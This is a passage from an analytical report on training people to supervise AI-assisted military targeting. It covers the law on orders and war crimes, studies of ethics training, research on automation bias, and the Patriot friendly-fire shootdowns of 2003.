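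Few armed forces give soldiers a right to refuse lawful orders on ethical grounds alone. Germany has gone further than most. In 2005 its Federal Administrative Court cleared a major who had refused on grounds of conscience to keep working on military software that he feared would support the war in Iraq. Operators in other countries can't count on similar treatment.

A machine's recommendation is not an order. Orders come from a government or a superior, and software is neither, so an operator who attacks a bus can't plead that the software ordered it. Rejecting the software's proposal is also not disobedience. Operators may find it difficult to tell orders from recommendations, though, because a target that an officer has approved and one that the software has only suggested may appear on the same screen in the same format. The display should show who, if anyone, has approved each target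 and what they checked.

A commander can also turn recommendations into orders by telling the crew to engage whatever the software marks. If the software is reliable and the area is empty sea, that may be lawful. If the crew knows that half the marks are civilian vehicles, the order begins to look manifestly unlawful, since it amounts to firing at civilians and soldiers alike. A safer standing order would let the crew stop any engagement on listed grounds without first proving that it was unlawful. An operator who did so would be following the commander's instructions, which would remove most of the risk of refusing.

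### What operators and commanders risk in criminal law

War crimes generally require intent and knowledge. An operator who approves a strike on a lorry carrying oxygen cylinders, honestly believing it is a launcher, has made a terrible mistake but hasn't intentionally attacked civilians. If the operator saw men unloading the cylinders and approved the strike anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the operator knew. For an excessive attack, the Rome Statute requires knowledge that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive", which is a high threshold.

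An operator who approves everything without looking falls between these cases. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) notes that lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. It adds that there is no agreed international definition of the crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. National law can cover some of this conduct. An American court-martial, for example, can convict someone of negligently failing in their duties. A careless operator is more likely to face a charge like this than a war crimes charge, though it is much less serious.

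Ignoring the software can also carry risks. If the system shows a warning that civilians are present and the operator fires anyway, the warning may become evidence that the operator knew. An operator who wrongly rejects a real launcher as a target has committed no war crime, though a force might discipline someone who repeatedly held fire without a reason. Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators trace a decision to a person, even as opaque software makes it harder to find out why a system acted as it did. A two-line note of what the operator saw, and why they stopped or continued, could therefore protect a careful operator.

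A commander may be guilty through their own decision, such as activating a weapon where they know it will hit civilians. They may also be guilty through *command responsibility*, under which commanders answer for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A commander must therefore act if they learn from the logs that a crew is approving strikes on vehicles it knows to be civilian.

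Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If a weapon attacks the clinic and no person intended it, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, and a machine can't be the guilty subordinate. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, nevertheless argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient. She thinks the main task is to define what commanders need before they can accept liability for a system, which she names as predictability, training and discipline.

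Bo and colleagues are less confident, finding it unclear when a commander would be criminally responsible for what such a weapon does, or when its developers could count as taking part in a crime. Their caution seems justified for individuals. West's position is stronger for states, which are responsible for breaches by their agents even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Even then, someone has to show that an unintended strike broke the law. It is sensible for a commander to record what they knew about the system's errors and the people in the area before activating it.

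### Using the legal adviser

The legal adviser can help an operator most before the mission. The adviser and commander can turn the law into conditions that a crew can check, such as a current list of clinics and schools, a minimum distance from each, and the grounds for stopping without permission. During the mission, an adviser at headquarters can help the commander with a hard case like the launcher beside the clinic, but can't review dozens of proposals an hour, so the crew needs to know which cases to call about. After a bad strike, the adviser should make sure someone preserves the logs and video before an update or routine deletion destroys them.

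Advisers need some training on the system too. A lawyer who misreads a 93% score as meaning that the vehicle is almost certainly a launcher will give confident advice based on that mistake. Before approving a plan, the lawyer should ask how often the software is wrong in this kind of terrain, how old the map is, and whether the operator will have time to intervene.

Terry and McQuinn found that soldiers in both Australia and the Philippines generally rated training by military legal officers poorly. The soldiers saw these officers as generalists from higher headquarters with no direct combat experience, and preferred instructors who could describe dilemmas they had faced and explain their choices. Junior soldiers in the Philippines did rate civilian lawyers from the ICRC highly, so combat experience isn't the only source of credibility. An obvious solution for a course on supervising autonomous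 weapons is to have a lawyer teach alongside an operator who has stopped a strike.

### Does instruction change what soldiers do?

All this assumes that teaching people law and ethics affects how they behave. The most detailed evidence comes from an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated a course the brigade received between December 2007 and January 2008, seven to eight months into a fifteen-month deployment.

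The course took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who then taught their own subordinates, until everyone in the brigade had taken part. The leaders used a script to discuss short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, which showed soldiers abusing villagers or trying to decide whether a child was a combatant. They connected the clips to situations the unit was facing.

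The researchers compared anonymous surveys of two random samples from the brigade, one taken several months before the course and the other about three months after it. In the second survey, 421 of the 500 soldiers they approached agreed to take part.

| What soldiers reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% | Yes |
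| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Stopped a unit member from mistreating a non-combatant | 5.0% | 2.9% | No |
| Unit members ignored the rules of engagement | 3% | 2.6% | No |
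| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |

These are large changes for such a short course, but they are self-reported, and each soldier decided what "unnecessarily" meant. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, so something else that happened between the surveys, such as a change in the brigade's missions or a new commander's priorities, could have caused the improvement. Warner and colleagues reply that misconduct across the force tended to rise with time in Iraq, and that the second sample had seen more of several kinds of combat, which was the strongest predictor of misconduct. That makes the improvement more impressive, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

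Some of the weakest results were for the behaviour most like an override. The share of soldiers who stopped a comrade fell slightly, perhaps because there was less mistreatment to stop, and reports of units ignoring the rules of engagement barely changed. Even after the course, about four in ten soldiers did not say that they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. The study also involved no software. Its subjects had to resist doing things that most of them probably knew were wrong, such as kicking a civilian, whereas an operator has to notice when the software has mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

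Terry and McQuinn discuss a scenario closer to a targeting decision. Their study draws on research that surveyed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers and included an experiment. Participants advised a commander on whether to strike an important bomb-maker in a residential area. The strike was likely to cause civilian casualties. One group received no further information. A second was told that the unit's legal officer thought the strike would violate IHL, a third that most of the unit thought it unethical, and a fourth was told both.

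In the Australian results, the two together reduced support for the strike the most, and officers responded more strongly than other ranks. In a separate test, the researchers varied the share of the peer group holding an opinion between 25%, 50% and 75%. Peer opinion moved participants in both armies towards restraint, but raising the share above 50% had less additional effect. A force may therefore not need to persuade everyone, and a crew of four with two people willing to question a strike may behave quite differently from a crew with none.

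The participants were answering a questionnaire, not making decisions in combat. Other people also told them about the problem, so they did not have to discover it themselves. If the software marks the oxygen lorry as a target and no one suspects a mistake, the legal officer has no reason to object and the unit has no ethical opinion to share.

In other research reported by Terry and McQuinn, Andrew Bell, who led the surveys of the two armies, found that American units in Iraq and Afghanistan used less violence against civilians when their officers had received more intensive training in restraint, even after he allowed for differences in combat leadership. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024) concludes from US Army surveys that such training can change both attitudes and behaviour. But the ICRC report on these surveys also found that soldiers' concern for protecting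 their own force and gaining a military advantage works against restraint. Both concerns would be strong in an operator watching a launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops.

A week-long exercise at the Australian Army's Royal Military College showed how much conditions affect whether people refuse to do wrong. Cadets went short of food and sleep while instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful and unethical acts, and many went along. When the cadets later heard anonymised recordings of their actions, they were shocked, and they said the experience had taught them more than any other about the need for a strong moral compass. The college has since made training under duress part of its ethics programme. A drone crew at the end of a night shift is often similarly tired, and has the further difficulty that nobody is openly asking it to do anything wrong.

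## Why people accept wrong recommendations

When targeting software wrongly marks a lorry as a rocket launcher, a crew may wrongly agree with it. Psychologists have studied this kind of agreement for decades, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, and recently with simulated military targets.

### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine instead of checking for oneself, produces two kinds of error. People make an error of *commission* when they act on bad advice, as when an operator approves a recommended strike on a lorry even though men are visibly unloading oxygen cylinders from it. They make an error of *omission* when they miss something because the machine did not flag it, such as a family standing outside the boxes the machine has drawn on the screen.

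Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how a computer aid affected people's decisions in a simulated flight task. They split 80 student volunteers into two groups, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). One group had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse, with a much lower response rate than the instruments-only group. They missed events that the computer failed to report and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

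The experiment shows that a person working with a computer doesn't necessarily catch everything that either would catch alone. This doesn't mean crews should work without software, because nobody can watch every road in a district the way a student in a basic simulator can watch every instrument.

People make several kinds of mistake when the evidence contradicts the machine's recommendation. Some stop checking part of the information. Some notice the contradiction but explain it away. Others look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in, so an operator may honestly report having checked a thermal image without having registered that it showed a cold engine.

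People can then misremember what they saw, which hides the mistake. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly airline-type scenarios. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An operator might likewise recall seeing rockets on a lorry that carried none, which is a good reason to keep the video.

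People can also learn a program's errors and repeat them without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased program kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and carried the bias over to ambiguous images. If this happens in targeting, switching the software off won't immediately restore a crew's independent judgement. A colleague who has used the same software for months may make the same errors, which would limit the value of a second opinion.

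### Rare errors and busy crews

*Complacency* is checking too little because the machine has worked well so far. Suppose software gets one recommendation in 500 wrong, and an operator reviews 50 a day. On average, an error occurs once every ten working days. Between errors, the operator puts effort into every check and finds nothing wrong, so their vigilance is likely to fade well before the next error.

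Consistently good software makes errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This can cancel much of the benefit of an upgrade. Suppose software makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and its operator catches eight of them. If an upgrade cuts the errors to four but the operator then catches only two, the same number get through as before.

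Operators are more likely to accept wrong recommendations when they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A drone operator who is also answering the radio and plotting a route will concentrate on those jobs, because nobody else is doing them. This is reasonable, since the software was supposed to free the operator for other work.

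Alberdi and colleagues object to the term "over-reliance". Drawing partly on a study of computer aids in health care, they argue that the term lumps together several mechanisms, and that training doesn't address all of them. An operator may miss an unmarked vehicle because a bright box drew their eyes to a different one. That operator might not trust the software, in which case a lecture about trust wouldn't help, though a different display might.

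Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. Wrong suggestions from software likewise lower radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience.

Training can be worthwhile without preventing every error. In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) but not errors of omission (missing something the system didn't flag). This is probably because a wary person can doubt a recommendation but gets no cue when the system is silent. The crews did no better than the people working alone, so a second operator at the same screen may miss the same vehicle as the first.

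Telling people they are accountable may not help much. When Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots this, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Perhaps conscientious pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

### Experiments with simulated targets

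*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

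The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest combined scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after receiving the AI's recommendation. The chance rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

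The short, general AI courses that governments now favour might therefore turn wary beginners into trusting ones. The evidence for this is thin, however. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the figure for the highest scores is based on few people. Horowitz and Kahn also counted every switch, including switches to the right answer. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

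In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants in a simulated drone campaign that mistakes could kill children, to raise the apparent stakes. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

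| When the robot disagreed | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had this effect even without a human shape. Online, people reversed 65.1% of their identifications when it was an inert machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. When the robot agreed with them, people became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

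Calling all of this overtrust seems too harsh. Participants could not look at the image again, and nobody told them how accurate they or the robot were. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%. Someone that unsure would expect even a perfect adviser to disagree almost half the time, so a robot that disagreed at random wouldn't have seemed faulty. Participants who gave in had also been less sure of their first answers than those who didn't. An operator with time to zoom in is better able to check a recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with military personnel.

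The closest evidence so far comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

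That is encouraging, but West Point's training may not be the reason. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets needed advice less, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in between. The design couldn't measure errors of omission. Cadets are students, so none of these experiments shows how serving operators treat a system they use every day.

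The cadets also showed signs of *trust calibration*, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to the description rather than to the adviser's performance. On a real weapon, the manufacturer might supply that description.

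### Seeing an error and being ready to object

An operator may accept a wrong recommendation because they can't tell that it is wrong, or because they suspect it is wrong but don't want to delay the mission. *Signal detection theory* separates these two problems. It treats the wrong recommendation as the signal and an override as the operator's report of having detected it.

Suppose every recommendation gives the operator some evidence that something is amiss. Wrong recommendations give more of it on average, but there is overlap, because some launchers look odd and some buses look like launchers. The operator overrides when the evidence passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the right and wrong recommendations are in the operator's eyes:

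d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. An operator who overrides 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones therefore has a sensitivity of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1.

Now suppose the commander starts complaining about lost targets. The operator can still tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as before, but wants more evidence before overriding, and soon overrides only half of the wrong ones. The share of right recommendations overridden also falls, to 1.7%, so the operator's record will look better to anyone who counts only needless overrides.

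| Operator | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ready to object | 95% | 31% | 2.1 |
| Moderately ready | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Under pressure to agree | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 |
| Less able, but very ready to object | 80% | 44% | 1.0 |

A moderately ready operator and a less able one can both catch 80% of wrong recommendations, but the less able one does so by refusing almost half of the sound ones. An instructor who counts only the errors caught would give them the same mark. Exercises therefore have to include both right and wrong recommendations, and instructors have to score how trainees respond to each.

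The remedy depends on whether operators fail to recognise a bad recommendation or recognise it and don't object. More time, a better camera or knowledge of how the software fails can raise their sensitivity to errors. Written authority to stop an attack, or a commander who thanks people for objecting, can lower their threshold for speaking up. Teaching someone more about decoys won't help if they already recognised the decoy and kept quiet. The West Point results don't fully separate these two problems. Cadets changed their answers less than civilians did after every kind of advice, so some of their resistance to bad advice may have been a general reluctance to change their minds.

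Pressure can make an operator less ready to object, so that they stop fewer wrong recommendations but also refuse fewer sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations to attack are wrong. An operator who is moderately ready to object stops 40 of them and refuses 95 sound ones. Under pressure, the same operator stops 25 and refuses about 16 sound ones. As a result, 15 more wrongful attacks and about 79 more sound ones go ahead.

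Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, N the harm of a needless override and M the harm of an accepted error, total harm is lowest when the operator overrides whenever

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (N / M)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the recommendation were wrong than if it were right. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, sound ones outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. If a wrongful attack is also 19 times as bad as a needless refusal, the operator should override once the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. An operator with a sensitivity of 2.1 would then catch about 86% of errors and refuse 14% of sound recommendations. If a wrongful attack is only five times as bad, the same operator using the best threshold would catch 67% of errors and refuse 5% of sound recommendations.

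Setting those weights is the commander's job, and if the commander never discusses them, each operator has to guess. The law also limits the commander's choice. A crew may not attack a target it hasn't verified merely because the commander dislikes refusals.

The method also requires someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026) criticise trust calibration on similar grounds in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They think it suits well-defined problems but not those in which people disagree about the goals or can't know the right answer. Instructors can therefore use the method to score how well trainees identify launchers, but not how well they judge proportionality.

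### Twenty seconds per target

Time pressure can affect both how well operators detect wrong recommendations and how readily they object to them. An operator with twenty seconds to decide can zoom in once but can't wait for a second drone, and asking for more time may delay everyone else.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected fighters. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The officers said the check mainly involved confirming that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

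Kahn and colleagues think reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They make this argument only in a footnote, and nobody outside the army has records showing how long a typical review took.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it may not describe automation bias. A check that a target is male can catch a woman whom the software has marked by mistake, but not a male teacher who shares a fighter's name. If commanders ordered only that check, the analysts weren't neglecting their duty by looking no further, and retraining them wouldn't fix the problem. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the failure is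 the organisation's, not that of the person at the screen.

Tempo became an issue again in the war with Iran, when the United States said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. Forty-two people, each working one eight-hour shift, could spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person spending 20 seconds on each could approve them all in under six hours. Staffs also normally prepare the targets for the first day of a war well in advance. To judge the quality of the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many people did them and when.

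The number of reviewers may be falling. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. A staff can use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to produce more of them. If 20 people each worked a twelve-hour shift and did nothing else, they could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes of one person's time.

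Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The signal detection example shows why they may be right. If reviewers have no time to find contrary evidence, their approval adds very little sensitivity, whatever their rank.

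### What is known about AI's part in the Minab strike

The strike on the school at Minab has become the main example in this argument, but it is easy to overstate the software's role. Maven, which is AI-assisted, recommended the site from an outdated record, but there is no evidence that it malfunctioned or chose to attack the school by itself. According to NDTV, the Pentagon says that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

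The public evidence doesn't establish whether speed and trust in the software turned human approval into a formality, as critics allege. A staff working by hand from the same database could have attacked the same building. To show automation bias, investigators would have to find out who reviewed the target, how long they took, whether they looked at a recent image, and whether they would have checked more carefully if Maven had not recommended it.

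One reported detail that fits the research is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. If a reviewer took the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the record, that was an error of omission, the kind that training about automation bias failed to reduce in Skitka and colleagues' crews. But this is only what some staff expected in general, and nobody has shown that it influenced the person who approved this target. The Pentagon's unpublished report may show whether it did.

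### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct recommendations. Parasuraman and Riley define *misuse* as excessive reliance on automation and *disuse* as the neglect of useful automation. AI researchers more often call reluctance to take a machine's advice *algorithm aversion*.

Rejecting a correct recommendation can also kill civilians, because the machine's advice is sometimes not to shoot. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it. The US Navy's investigation credited Aegis with less. It found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship. On either account,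 the crew would have done better to rely on the system.

Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. If half of a recogniser's flags are wrong, an operator may start dismissing flags without looking. The same thing can happen with warnings that civilians are present. Seeing software fail also tends to affect people more than a long run of successes, so a crew may distrust a system for weeks after one memorable mistake, even if engineers have fixed the fault.

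It is hard to say how common disuse, the rejection of correct advice, is among soldiers. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them readier to take good advice. But the cadets' figure may be too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should have been roughly 520 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. If it does cover all of them, a cadet who had already answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice, and the true rate of rejection would be lower, perhaps much lower.

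Distrust also depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot could give moral advice. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None of them described following the robot blindly, although people don't always know what has influenced them. An operator might therefore question software's advice on whether a strike is right but miss a factual error, such as a bus identified as a launcher, because they accept the identification without checking it.

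Simply telling crews to be more sceptical is risky. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 needed to give their system's data less weight, but the Vincennes crew needed to give their own system's data more. A crew that had practised for only one of these situations would be badly prepared for the other.

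## What air defence accidents showed about training

For decades, air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire automatically, and official inquiries have examined their worst mistakes in detail. The American Patriot missile system entered service in the early 1980s. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

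John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, studied the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had begun its descent and was just below 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the British board of inquiry found.

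The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. They queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

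Several identification measures had failed at once. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was working on its own, not that the weapon fired by itself.)

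The software worked as programmed. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use around the world, and the criteria were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

The board also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, not those specific to Iraq, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board therefore listed training as a contributory factor, although it considered the crew fully trained. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence.

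The often-repeated claim that the crew had only ten seconds conflicts with the board's figure. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters to an instructor because a crew with ten seconds can do little more than follow a habit, while a minute is long enough to call the next battery or watch whether the track turns.

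### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. Hawley writes that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Eleven days after the first accident, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre ordered a launch, and the missiles killed one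 of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley describes the order differently. In his account, the officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. The standby rule was meant to add a human check, but it turned a routine instruction into an order to fire. Crews had less than two weeks of war to get used to the rule.

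The accounts also differ about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not explain how. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had created a false track. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, found no missile, and locked on to the jet instead. If he is right, an IFF query aimed at the false track might have revealed nothing about the jet, and the lack of a reply would again have seemed to confirm that the track was a missile.

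Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile in flight. He thinks the recommendation was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage.

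The panel was much more critical of how the system told friend from foe. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems also shared far less information than people assumed. Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

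At that ratio, a system that mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile will raise about four false alarms for every nine correct warnings, so almost a third of its missile warnings will be wrong. There were actually more chances to misidentify an aircraft, because about 60 Patriot units were deployed and several might track the same one. The panel put the number of possible observations in the millions.

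A crew whose exercises contain only missiles never experiences this. The panel wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with changes to software, displays and training. Its full report, quoted by Hawley, also recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

### Drills in place of judgement

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory for help in keeping crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was more interested in how the Army had made the two accidents almost inevitable than in their details.

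Hawley's explanation starts with Patriot's design. Engineers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' courses never covered this. After Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became confident in the automatic mode. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

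Much of the remaining training consisted of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews practised set procedures until they were fast and accurate, and the Army took this as evidence that they were ready for combat. Drilling is a reasonable way to learn to set up a radar, but not to learn to decide whether a radar track is really a missile, because a crew can perform every step correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, as the Tornado's loss showed. The board judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

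In Hawley's view, crews need to work through hard cases that stretch their understanding of how the system reaches its conclusions. That takes time, but the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and moved them to other jobs before they became proficient.

This evidence comes from accidents, not from an experiment comparing crews trained in different ways. Hawley had also argued against relying on the automatic mode since 1992, so the accidents supported his own warnings. But the British board, the Army board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training, which makes it hard to dismiss the diagnosis as one man's theory. Hawley doesn't claim that training would solve everything. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

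### What the Army changed

Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during that war, and no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction was never tested. Waiting for the Air Force's permission could easily have taken longer than an incoming missile's flight. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

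According to Hawley, the Army's most important change was to accept that the system could be wrong. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now teach crews how to query the system for evidence that confirms or contradicts its identification. But courses did not become much longer, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum.

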